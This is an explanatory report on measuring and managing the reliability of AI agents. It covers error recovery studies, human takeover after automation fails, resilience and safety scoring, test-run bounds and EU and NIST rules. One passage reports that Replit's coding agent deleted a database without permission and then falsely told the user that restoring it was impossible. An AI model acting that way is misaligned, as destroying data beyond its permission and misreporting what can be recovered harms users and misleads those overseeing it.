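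Another model can sometimes repair an agent's errors better than the agent itself can. Hu and colleagues trained a small open model on 8,577 examples of successful recovery and had it take over partway through runs that Kimi-K3 had failed. When it took over immediately after the mistake, the trained model completed 16.6% of the tasks, compared with 11.6% for Kimi-K3, although Kimi-K3 was far better at doing tasks from the beginning. The advantage disappeared when the trained model took over 15 or more steps after the mistake. Training on successful runs of the same tasks helped much less than training on recoveries. It raised the share of errors noticed from 19.9% to 23.6%, while training on recoveries raised it to 35.2%.

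### Going back to before the mistake

An agent can also try to return the computer to an earlier state and continue from there. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested this on desktops in *Lost in Recovery*. They took successful runs that gave the same outcome when repeated and led the agent off course partway through each one. The agent then had to restore the earlier state.

A screenshot can't show whether the agent restored the earlier state, because a hidden settings file may have changed while the screen looks the same. Bang and colleagues therefore replayed the remaining actions of the successful run from the restored state. If the state was the same, those actions should finish the task. They combined this replay with a comparison of the screens. In matching human judgement, the combined test had a win rate of 63% against a version without the replay, but only 54% against GPT-5.4 as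 the judge, so its advantage over a good AI judge was small.

Agents working on their own rarely returned to the earlier state. When the researchers instead asked a model to restore that state, and gave it a picture of the target and some context, recovery rates rose more than tenfold. The agents apparently had the ability to recover but didn't use it unprompted. However, the model given this task had a large advantage, since it didn't have to notice the error or decide how far back to go.

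On phones, Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *AndroidFlux*, separated the cost of an error from the cost of taking over a half-finished task. They restored 312 runs by 21 models to the moment just before the first error and the moment just after it, then let other agents continue. Three of the agents had these success rates, in percent:

| Agent | From the beginning | Just before the error | Just after the error |
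|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-7B | 57 | 40 | 27 |
| Gemini Flash 3.5 Computer Use | 40 | 58 | 40 |
| Gemini Flash 3.8 | 59 | 58 | 62 |

GUI-Owl-7B lost 16 points when it took over a partly completed task that contained no error, and another 13 when the earlier work did contain one. Gemini Flash 3.5 Computer Use gained from the earlier work but lost that gain when there was an error, while Gemini Flash 3.8 coped with both. An inherited history can lower one model's score and raise another's, which is a reason for caution about the rankings in SecondChance too.

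Lim and colleagues also compared two ways of helping an agent recover. Rewinding to just before the error raised success by 8.8 points when the error came within the first three steps, but by only 3.4 points when it came after at least seven. Giving the agent one correct repair action made no useful difference for early errors (−1.0 points) but raised success by 5.9 points for late ones. They compared rewinding with leaving the error in place, but compared the correct action with a wrong one, which probably makes the correct action look more helpful.

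The software around the model made a larger difference. On a smaller set of 80 cases checked by people, Gemini Flash 3.0 alone succeeded in 27.5% after an error. Within MobileRun, a framework that has the model reassess the screen and plan again, it succeeded in 67.5%. MobileRun also raised its success from the beginning, from 40% to 79%, so part of the gain is greater competence, but the retention ratio rose too, from 0.69 to 0.86. Longer reasoning did not help consistently. It raised GPT-5.6 Terra's success after an error from 27.5% to 45% but lowered Gemini Flash 3.0's from 41% to 27.5%.

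### Can one number predict recovery?

Vuddanti and Chittiprolu (2026), in *Recoverability Has a Law*, claim that a simple efficiency score predicts how well an agent recovers from tool failures. They first define a loss for each run,

L = Σₜ γᵗ · (failₜ + λ · cₜ / c_max),

where failₜ is 1 if step t ends in an unresolved tool failure and 0 otherwise, cₜ is the number of tokens the step used, and c_max is the highest such number in any step. They set γ to 0.9, so each step counts 10% less than the one before, and λ to 0.5. The **expected recovery regret** (ERR) is the agent's average loss minus that of the best possible agent facing the same faults. The **efficiency score** is

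ES = RR / (1 + λC),

where RR is the share of runs that succeed and C is their cost on a scale from 0 to 1. The proposed law is

ERR ≈ (1 − ES) / (1 − γ) = 10 · (1 − ES).

The derivation assumes that the pattern of faults stays constant, that costs have a limit and vary little, and that extra loss grows roughly in proportion to failures and cost. The researchers tested the law on open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using four tool-use benchmarks. For an agent without a recovery method, the law predicted a regret of 6.88 and the researchers observed 7.17. For FORTIFY, their own method, it predicted 1.86 and they observed 1.87. Across five methods, the law's average error was about 2%, compared with 15% and 19% for two other ways of combining success and cost.

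That is a very close fit, but there are problems with the reported numbers. Nobody knows the best possible agent, so Vuddanti and Chittiprolu used the tested method with the lowest loss in its place. That method's regret should be 0, because its loss is subtracted from itself. Yet the lowest regret they report is 1.87, for FORTIFY. Different methods might have had the lowest loss in different settings, or the reference might have been a method they didn't list, but they don't explain which.

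The derivation also drops a term that isn't small. It starts from the failure rate, 1 − RR, and rewrites it as

1 − RR = (1 − ES) − (RR − ES).

It then treats the last bracket as negligible. For FORTIFY, RR is 0.947 and ES is 0.814, so the bracket is 0.133 out of a total of 0.186. Keeping it would give a predicted regret of 10 × 0.053 = 0.53 instead of 1.86. The formula may still describe the data, but this argument doesn't explain why.

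The claim that the efficiency score predicts regret also needs caution. Both are measured by running the agent, and both get worse with more failures and higher costs, so a strong relationship is unsurprising. Vuddanti and Chittiprolu acknowledge that the shared reference method may account for some of the fit and that they haven't tested a different one. A better test would calculate the score on one set of faults and use it to predict regret on another, with newer models.

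Even if confirmed, the law would cover only part of recovery. The researchers exclude cases in which repairs leave lasting changes that affect later steps, and such changes are common when agents edit accounts and files. The efficiency score also counts a run as a success without checking for remaining damage, so the AppWorld runs that finished the task but left a duplicate payment would raise the score. In SecondChance, the models ranked differently depending on the measure. With repair guidance on τ²-bench, Llama-3.3-70B corrected 26% of errors but fully recovered from none, while Qwen3.5-35B-A3B corrected 8% and fully recovered from 5%.

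## Can people recover after the system has failed?

When an agent doesn't repair its own mistake, people have to. Four measurements describe how well they do it. **Time to detect** runs from the start of the failure until someone notices it, and **time to restore** runs from then until service is back to normal. Some engineers measure time to restore from the start of the failure instead, so evaluators should state which definition they use. The **share of damage reversed** is the number of harmful changes that people undid, divided by the number the system made. **Effort** is the number of person-hours they spent on the recovery.

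Suppose the broadband company's agent wrongly closes forty open requests at nine on Monday morning. A supervisor notices at nine the next morning, and she and a colleague spend three hours fixing the error. They restore 38 of the requests, but the other two customers have already moved to another provider. The time to detect is 24 hours, the time to restore is 3 hours, the share reversed is 95%, and the effort is 6 person-hours. Even an instant repair would have shortened the 27-hour failure by only 3 hours.

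### Adding up lost performance

In 2003, Michel Bruneau and colleagues combined the depth and the duration of a failure in a single number, in work on how communities withstand earthquakes. Write Q(t) for performance at time t as a percentage of normal, t₀ for the start of the failure and t₁ for the moment of full restoration. The resilience loss is

RL = ∫ [100 − Q(t)] dt, from t₀ to t₁,

which is the area between normal and actual performance on a graph. Its unit here is the percentage-point hour.

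A system that falls to 40% of normal for 2 hours loses 60 × 2 = 120 percentage-point hours. One that falls to 80% for 20 hours loses 20 × 20 = 400. The milder failure loses more than three times as much because it lasts ten times as long, which can easily happen if nobody notices it. If someone had fixed it after 2 hours, the system would have lost only 40.

The same calculation applies to the support model whose accuracy dropped from 92.5% to 80% in the second country. It was performing at 86.5% of its normal level, a shortfall of 13.5 percentage points. If nobody detects the drop for a week (168 hours), the loss is 13.5 × 168, or about 2,270 percentage-point hours. A complete outage would have to last almost 23 hours to cause the same loss.

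The two failures may not be equally bad. During an outage, messages wait and everyone knows why, while a misrouted message may sit in the wrong queue with nobody looking for it. For an ambulance service, though, the deep, short failure could easily be worse. The integral gives every lost point of performance the same weight, whatever the time of day. It also excludes any harm that remains after performance returns to normal. If an agent pays out wrong refunds for an hour and then works perfectly, its resilience loss is small even if the company never gets the money back. Evaluators therefore need to report the share of damage reversed alongside the integral.

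### The person who has to take over

Many recovery plans rely on a person stepping in when the automatic system fails. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, used examples from industrial plants and flight decks to argue that automation can make that person worse at taking over. An experienced plant operator changes a setting with few actions and the output moves smoothly to its new level, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching an automatic controller may perform like a novice when it fails. The failure is also likely to happen in unusual conditions, which call for more skill than normal.

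The operator also has to know what is going on, as well as how to do the job. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over suddenly has to act on very little information. A clerk at the broadband company might remember how to sort messages but not know which customers the agent has already promised a refund.

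Asking people to watch the system more closely doesn't solve this. Bainbridge cited studies showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working.

She also rejected graceful degradation as a goal for computers, arguing that "automatic systems should fail obviously". A controller that keeps compensating for a growing fault can hide the fault until it can no longer be controlled. Requiring degradation to be visible as well as gradual addresses part of this objection. But a slow decline on a dashboard is still easier to miss than a stopped system, and the 20-hour failure above is the kind of case she was concerned about.

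Her remedies include letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Where stopping is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. Failures that unfold within seconds, too fast for anyone to work out what is happening, need a reliable automatic response. If no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, nobody should build the process. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice.

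Bainbridge's paper argues from earlier studies and doesn't measure how large these effects are. A 2012 reassessment, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, examined case studies from three fields and concluded that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained.

### How quickly drivers take over

The largest body of measurements comes from automated driving. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. Takeover time is the time from a warning or a critical event on the road until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. Across 520 experimental conditions, the mean was 2.72 seconds, and the means for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

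Much of that range reflects how long drivers chose to take. The slowest result came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. In experiments that compared long and short time budgets, drivers took 1.35 seconds longer on average when they had more time. They may use the extra time to check the mirrors or adjust their seat. More worryingly, holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds. Drivers were also about a second faster the second time they had to take over, so a test that repeats the failure will make people look better prepared than they are.

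A carmaker can't derive a safe warning time from the 2.72-second average. Crashes depend on the slowest drivers, and some experiments excluded drivers who never reacted from the average. Nearly all the studies used simulators. A fast response may also be a bad one, since some drivers under time pressure braked or steered dangerously hard. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge all these limits and decline to recommend a general time budget.

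Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and came to a similar view. They calculated that 1,143 takeovers in real cars, reported by four manufacturers, took an average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure in the meta-analysis. They conclude that no fixed time budget can suit every driver and situation, and propose that the car instead predict how long the current driver will need and add a buffer. The buffer shouldn't be too long, because drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm.

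*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) examines what happens after a driver takes over. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads, in cars that control speed and steering while the driver supervises. In 2,031 of the cases they analysed, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. For these cases, they calculated the time to collision, which is how long the two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of them, the lowest time to collision was shorter in the five seconds after the handover than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the handover.

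This doesn't show that the drivers made things worse. The gap was already closing in all these cases, so the time to collision would tend to keep falling until the brakes took effect, and nobody knows what the car would have done if it had stayed in control. But an evaluator who stopped measuring when the driver took over would have recorded a completed takeover while the danger was still growing. The moment of takeover is also ambiguous, because in 65.6% of takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver had begun to act before the system disengaged.

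### Endoscopists without their AI

Few medical AI studies have directly tested Bainbridge's claim about fading skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). They studied colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and an AI system can mark possible polyps on the screen. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

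The study covered 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. It compared examinations they did without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the system with those they did without AI in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The doctors had apparently become worse at working without AI.

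The study was observational, though, and did not assign patients or periods at random. The review lists a trend over time, the season and a change in the mix of patients as other possible explanations. If doctors preferred to use the new system on the patients most likely to have adenomas, the patients examined without it would have fewer adenomas to find, and the detection rate would fall without any loss of skill. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a short commentary, also advises caution about the finding.

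A later Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and in 27.2% after they stopped, a difference that chance could easily explain.

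Among the seven less experienced doctors, the detection rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. The final rate was higher than the first largely because several doctors with low detection rates did very few examinations in the last phase. When Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for who had done each examination, almost none of that gain remained, so the figures are little evidence that the doctors learned from the system.

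The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients during the second period, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the loss may be temporary. The Norwegian experts also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may have had little reason to rely on it.

The Polish comparison is the closer match for someone planning for a sudden failure, because the doctors who have to work without the AI will have been using it the day before. The Norwegian result suggests that they may recover their skill if the failure lasts. It would help to know how the rate changed over the first few days after the switch, but the trial reports one figure for the whole last phase.

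### Rollback, and what it can't undo

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted a database without permission. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* reports that saved versions called checkpoints made it possible to reverse the deletion, but the agent had told Lemkin that restoration was impossible. Replit's spokesperson said that the agent had hallucinated this claim, and that the company had since made sure the agent searched Replit's documentation to make its answers more accurate.

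The data could be recovered, but the report the user got about recovery was false, and it came from the same agent that had caused the damage. A user who believed it might have given up or spent days rebuilding the data by hand. Better documentation makes this mistake less likely, but a restore button that works without the agent would protect the user even when the agent is wrong.

There are several ways to make an agent's actions reversible. IT Brew describes a Rubrik product that rolls back an agent's changes to files, databases and code using snapshots, which store the whole state at one moment. Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC recommends that agents leave critical changes to an ordinary script, which can write an "undo file" containing the original state or the exact reverse operation. Another consultant, CJ Combs, set up a temporary store for new records at a cleaning company so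 that an employee could undo an overwrite.

Snapshots and undo files restore different things. Suppose the broadband company takes a snapshot at midnight, the agent wrongly closes forty requests at ten, and the supervisor notices at four. Restoring the snapshot reopens the requests but also erases everything else staff entered that day, so more good work is lost the longer a failure goes unnoticed. An undo file reverses only the forty closures, although it may clash with later changes to the same records.

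Neither method works outside the company's own systems. Rubrik's Devvret Rishi told IT Brew that bank transfers and other actions outside a company's control are harder to reverse. A rollback can also add to the damage. If the agent paid a refund and staff restore a snapshot taken before the payment, the records no longer show the refund, and the agent may pay it again. The company needs a separate list of everything the agent sent outside the company, so that it can ask for money back or send a correction.

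Such actions are easier to stop before they happen. For a client's scheduling agent, Combs added a step that shows the proposed meeting and asks the user to confirm it. A short delay can also help. If the system holds outgoing e-mails for ten minutes, staff can cancel them, but only if they notice the mistake in that time.

### Choosing how to recover

People can often return a system to a safe state in more than one way. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that installs a software update from a server that attackers have taken over. The machine then takes part in an attack on other computers. Someone could cut the machine's network connection within seconds, remove the update, restore a backup, or wipe the disk and change every password. The more thorough options leave less risk but take longer and may destroy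 data.

Li and colleagues define harm recovery as getting from a harmful state to a safe one in the way that people would prefer. In symbols, the agent should follow the policy

π* = arg max E[R(τ)], subject to s_T ∈ S_safe,

where τ is the sequence of states and actions that a policy π produces, s_T is the last state in that sequence, and R measures how good people judge the whole recovery to be. The condition rules out any plan that doesn't end in a safe state, and R ranks the rest.

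To find out what people value, the researchers asked 20 people with programming skills to compare recovery plans and explain their choices. From the answers they drew eight qualities:

- how fully the plan deals with the harm
- whether it stays focused on the core problem
- how likely it is to work
- how fast it is
- whether it prevents a repeat
- whether it avoids new harm
- how well it informs those affected
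- whether it respects the user's choices

They then collected 1,130 comparisons between pairs of plans. People generally preferred fast, narrowly targeted plans, even when these were less thorough. How much each factor mattered depended on the setting. For example, communication and the user's choices mattered more in scenarios about mental health support.

But people often disagreed. On the 130 pairs that two people rated, Cohen's kappa was 0.15, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that people value different things, but it could also mean that many of the choices were close to guesses. Asking the same people again a week later would help distinguish these explanations, since someone with firm values should give the same answer twice.

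The researchers used the comparisons to train a small model that picks one of ten candidate plans. They tested it on BackBench, a set of 50 tasks on Linux desktops where an agent has already done damage, such as posting a file of sensitive employee data in a public channel. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the recoveries, with or without the trained model's choice of plan. Human judges compared complete recoveries in pairs. From a statistical model fitted to their judgments, the researchers estimated that judges would prefer the recovery with the chosen plan 67% of the time. The figure was 61% when a general-purpose model chose the plan using the eight qualities as written criteria, without being trained on the comparisons.

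These scores are relative, so the higher-rated recovery may still undo little of the damage. The judges' preference for quick fixes may also mislead them, because a plan that stops the attack but leaves the stolen passwords valid can look fine until someone uses them. BackBench assumes the harm has already been detected, and the judges rated the recoveries without carrying them out.

### Designing a recovery trial with real users

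A recovery trial would have to make a system fail while people are relying on it and follow them until they have put things right. The broadband company could run one on a copy of its support system, with invented customers, so nobody loses real money. Participants would agree beforehand to take part in a trial where something might go wrong, but they would not be told what or when.

Staff would first work with the agent long enough to form habits. Then, without warning, the agent would mistakenly close forty requests as duplicates, e-mail the customers and pay out five refunds. Because the researchers planted the failure, they would know the correct records and could calculate the share of damage that staff reversed. They could also count new damage, such as a real duplicate that someone reopened. A rollback would not undo the e-mails and refunds, so the test would also show whether staff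 notice that these remain.

The right control group depends on the question. To find out whether an undo file helps, the researchers would give everyone the same failure and a random half of them the file. To test whether using the agent weakens people's ability to recover, they would need a comparison group that had kept doing the work by hand and then cleaned up the same forty closures. This second test takes months, but a company could build it into the launch by giving the agent to randomly chosen teams first. Some participants should also have a session with no failure, because people who expect one may report problems that don't exist.

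The first clock would start at the first wrong closure and stop at the first recorded action that shows someone noticed, such as a report to a supervisor. The second would stop when the records have been corrected as far as possible. The results have to include people who never notice. Suppose six of ten participants notice after 10 minutes and the other four don't notice during a two-hour session. The average among those who noticed is 10 minutes. Counting the other four at 120 minutes each raises it to 54, which is still too low because they would have taken longer than 120 minutes, possibly much longer.

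Drivers were much faster the second time, so each participant should face only one failure. This requires a large trial. If half the staff normally repair everything repairable and an undo file raises this to 70%, the researchers would need about 90 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Existing studies have covered parts of this design, but none of those described here timed people from the start of an agent's failure until they had restored the records. Zhang and colleagues combined driving experiments that confronted people with critical events, compared conditions and measured takeover time, which ends at the driver's first intervention. Wang and Zhou tracked the car beyond that point, but without a planted failure or a control group. The endoscopy studies measured doctors' unaided work after regular use of AI, and Morey, Rayo and Woods gave nurses misleading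 predictions, but neither group had any damage to repair. In SecondChance, the researchers checked the restored records much as this trial would, but agents did the repairs. Li and colleagues added human preferences about how to recover.

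## How should the measurements be combined into a decision to deploy?

Suppose the broadband company has run its support agent through all of these tests and knows how often the agent succeeds, how much of its accuracy it keeps when the wording changes, how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and how often it breaks a rule. To decide whether to deploy the agent, the company could combine these measurements into a single score with one pass mark, or keep them separate and set a minimum for each.

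### Two agents with the same score

Rabanser and colleagues publish both a score and a profile. Their twelve metrics fall into four groups, and the overall score averages three of the groups:

R = (consistency + robustness + predictability) / 3.

Consistency is the mean of three scores: outcome consistency, how similar the agent's actions and their order are from run to run, and how steady its costs are. Robustness is the mean of the capped retention ratios for tool faults, interface changes and paraphrases. Predictability is 1 minus the Brier score. Safety, the fourth group, is not included in the average.

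Take two hypothetical agents, F and G:

| | F | G |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Similarity of actions | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Steadiness of costs | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| **Consistency** | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Tool faults | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Interface changes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrases | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| **Robustness** | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| **Predictability** | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| **Overall score R** | 0.85 | 0.85 |

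F often gives different results when it repeats a task, while G loses 30% of its accuracy when customers reword their requests. F might suit staff who can check a result and run the agent again. G might suit a web form where customers pick their request from a menu, so the wording never varies. The company would need the profile to choose between them, because the overall score doesn't show this difference.

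Weighting the three groups equally also doesn't weight the twelve metrics equally. Outcome consistency counts for one ninth of R and predictability for one third, so a gain of 0.1 in predictability makes up for a loss of 0.3 in outcome consistency. Using any weighted average means accepting such trades at the same rate, however bad one of the scores gets. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the right weights depend on the job. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be of little use, so its owner could leave consistency out.

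The scales aren't equivalent either. An agent that states 50% confidence in everything gets 0.75 for predictability, although its confidence is useless. An agent with a 50% chance of succeeding at each task gets close to 0 for outcome consistency, given enough runs.

Rabanser and colleagues want their metrics to be independent of accuracy, but the Brier score also depends on accuracy. System U, which was 70% accurate and stated 70% confidence every time, would get 0.79 for predictability. A system that was 95% accurate and stated 95% confidence every time would get 0.95, although its confidence would be no better at identifying errors.

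### Why safety stays out of the average

The safety score is

1 − P(violation) × E(severity | violation),

where P(violation) is the share of tasks on which the agent breaks a rule, and the second term is the average severity on those tasks. A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. Rabanser and colleagues keep this score separate because the worst violations are rare, and averaging would hide them. They treat any deterioration in safety as a breach of a hard constraint, which good results elsewhere can't offset.

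Suppose agent F discloses one customer's data to another on 1% of requests and breaks no other rule. Its safety score is 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. If safety were a fourth group with equal weight, F's overall score would *rise* from 0.85 to 0.885.

The safety score is also an average, so it has the same weakness to a lesser degree. An agent that commits a low-severity violation on 4% of requests gets 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99, the same score as an agent that leaks data on 1% of requests. If a low-severity violation costs the company £10 and a data leak costs £20,000, then over 10,000 requests the low-severity violations cost £4,000 and the leaks £2 million. Yet a leak has only four times the weight of a low-severity violation in the score. A company would do better to set a separate limit for each level of severity, such as one data leak in 10,000 requests.

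### How many clean runs does a claim need?

A limit like that is hard to verify. If an agent's chance of a severe failure on each run is p, the probability of n independent runs without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability drops to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is approximately

p ≈ 3/n.

With no failures in 300 runs, the company can claim a failure rate below 1%. At 10,000 requests a week, a rate just under 1% would still mean almost 100 severe failures a week. To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000, the company needs 30,000 runs without a failure, or about 47,000 in total if one fails.

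The formula also requires the runs to be independent. Five runs on each of τ-bench's 26 verified airline tasks make 130 runs, which would give an upper bound of 2.3% on the failure rate if none failed. But an agent may always fail on a certain kind of request, and repeating the 26 tasks won't reveal this if none of them includes such a request. Counting each task once gives a bound of about 11%.

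Testing the dangerous cases separately can save a lot of work. Suppose a data leak can happen only on requests that involve a second person's account, and these are 1% of all requests. Then 300 runs on such requests without a leak put an upper bound of 1% on their leak rate, which is 1 in 10,000 requests overall. This works only if the company is right about where leaks can happen.

Testing can't be enough for the rarest failures. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which would take three billion clean hours to confirm by this method. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear reactors also rely on analysis of what could fail and how. The counterpart for an agent is to make some failures impossible. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, recommend describing an agent's work as carefully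 as a junior operator's, giving the agent no more authority than an untrusted account, and putting it behind checks it can't waive. If the payment tool refuses refunds above £50, the company still needs to test that tool, but it doesn't need 30,000 runs to rule out a refund of £5,000.

### What a shift does to the bound

Even a bound from 30,000 runs holds only for the mix of cases in the test. In the first country, one message in ten mixed two languages, so 300 clean runs would include about 30 mixed messages. Those 30 runs alone can't rule out a failure rate of 10% on mixed messages. In the second country, six messages in ten are mixed, so that rate would produce severe failures on 6% of all messages. The bound therefore rises from 1% to 6%, even though the agent hasn't changed.

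That calculation assumes covariate shift and an agent that does as well as before on each type of message. After a concept shift, such as the transfer of router exchanges to the billing team, old runs on the affected messages are no evidence of how well the agent will handle them now. The test also provides no evidence about types of message it didn't include.

Pan and colleagues therefore require a reliability claim to include a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions, and documented evidence. The evidence is no longer valid once the model, the data or the tools change. They want the company to record every change, even to a prompt, and retest whatever it affects. A company that updates its agent every month would find it hard to maintain a claim based on 30,000 runs, which is another reason to build hard limits into the tools. Rabanser and colleagues add that testers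 should repeat their tests regularly, because conditions can drift even when the agent stays the same.

### Will better models make these tests unnecessary?

A model that is always right is also perfectly consistent, and it can truthfully state 100% confidence in every answer. Rabanser and colleagues accept that reliability follows from capability in the limit of perfect accuracy, but they regard the argument for improving capability alone as "practically vacuous" because current models are far from that limit on realistic tasks. They also expect harder benchmarks to keep appearing as models improve.

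The objection is partly right even before the limit. Agent M has a 0.9 chance of success on each task and an outcome consistency of 0.64. Raising that chance to 0.99 would raise its consistency to 0.96. Newer models are also better calibrated and break fewer rules, and Google has reported significant progress over six months on *Humanity's First Exam*, its own benchmark of easy questions.

Consistency has improved little over two years, despite large gains in accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues found that discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but got worse on GAIA in some of the most recent models. The overall score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. They suggest that τ-bench's more structured tasks make consistent behaviour easier, though they don't rule out other causes.

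Part of the flat trend may come from the score itself. Two thirds of the consistency group measures whether an agent takes similar steps at similar cost. A customer who gets the right refund may not care about either. But outcome consistency is also low, so the choice of metrics can't explain the whole pattern.

Benchmark errors can also distort the measurements, since an agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. When Rabanser and colleagues dropped the 24 faulty tasks from τ-bench, predictability and safety scores improved for almost every agent, but consistency and robustness scores did not reliably improve. Outside readers also found a mistake in how an earlier version of the paper calculated outcome consistency, which the researchers corrected.

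On this evidence, more capable models are more reliable in some ways but not others, so a company can't infer the rest of a model's reliability profile from its accuracy. Better models will also be more expensive to test, because rarer failures take more runs to find. If an agent fails on one request in ten, 30 runs will almost certainly reveal the problem, but if it fails on one in a thousand, the same confidence takes about 3,000 runs.

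### Does anyone check before the action takes effect?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents should be more reliable the more autonomously they act. A programmer who reads a coding assistant's suggestion before accepting it can discard a bad one, and they think this review explains why coding assistants are widely used despite being far from reliable. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable when working on its own.

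Nobody reviewed the output when Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. He bought a full-fare ticket, and the airline refused the discount because its policy didn't allow such claims. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and that the customer should have checked elsewhere. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected these arguments and ordered the airline to pay damages.

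How much a reviewer lowers the threshold depends on how many errors the reviewer catches. If the agent's error rate is e and reviewers catch a share c of the errors, the rate of errors that take effect is

e × (1 − c).

Suppose the broadband company will tolerate one wrong action in 100. An agent that acts alone then needs an error rate of at most 1%. If staff review every action and catch 80% of the errors, the agent's error rate can be as high as 5%. The clerk who accepted 15 of 20 wrong suggestions caught only 25%, and with reviewers like her the limit would be 1.3%, hardly higher than with no review. The nurses also followed misleading predictions, so the company shouldn't assume a high catch rate and should measure it with planted errors before relying on it.

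The review also has to happen before the agent acts. A supervisor who reads the log the next morning can help with recovery but can't stop a refund that has already been sent. The company can set thresholds for each type of action instead of for the agent as a whole, so that the agent sends routine replies by itself but needs approval for refunds.

### What NIST and the EU AI Act ask for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. As Pan and colleagues summarise it, the framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "measure", an organisation should demonstrate that the remaining risk is within its tolerance and that the system can fail safely, particularly if it must operate beyond the limits of its knowledge. This is close to graceful degradation as defined here, but NIST lets each organisation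 decide how much risk to tolerate. Pan and colleagues also describe a 2026 draft that adds a four-stage procedure: state the objectives, build an evaluation for the context, take the measurements and question the evidence.

The European Union's AI Act is binding, and Article 15, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, though it sets no numerical threshold. The systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when they interact with people or other systems. Providers can use backups or fail-safe plans to achieve this, and they must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions.

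These duties do not yet apply. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them:

- **2 December 2027** for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include some biometric systems.
- **2 August 2028** for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

An X-ray classifier sold as a medical device could fall into the later group. The broadband company's support agent would probably not count as high-risk.

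Systems already on the market before these dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. This exemption doesn't account well for distribution shift, because a change in inputs can make a system much less reliable without changing its design.

The European Union attributed the delay partly to the late arrival of technical standards. A harmonised standard translates a legal requirement into something a company can implement and check. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a standard gives a presumption of conformity once the Commission has reviewed it and the EU's Official Journal has published its reference. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) reports that the two European standards bodies adopted exceptional measures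 in October 2025 to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. One measure was to form a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts.

The first standard, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026. It covers quality management, the subject of Article 17 (BSI, *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management*, 2026). The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert gives 14 October 2026 as the date it starts to apply as a harmonised standard.

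Work on Article 15 is further behind. The comment period for a joint draft on accuracy and robustness closed on 6 January 2026, according to the Serbian standards body ISS. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* listing now titles that part of the series "Transparency". The *AI trustworthiness framework* entry from DIN, the German standards body, shows robustness as a separate project that began on 4 August 2026 and gives the same start date for accuracy. The standards bodies therefore appear to have split the joint draft. In the meantime, the Spanish agency AESIA offers a legally non-binding guide to robustness.

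### How to pass without improving

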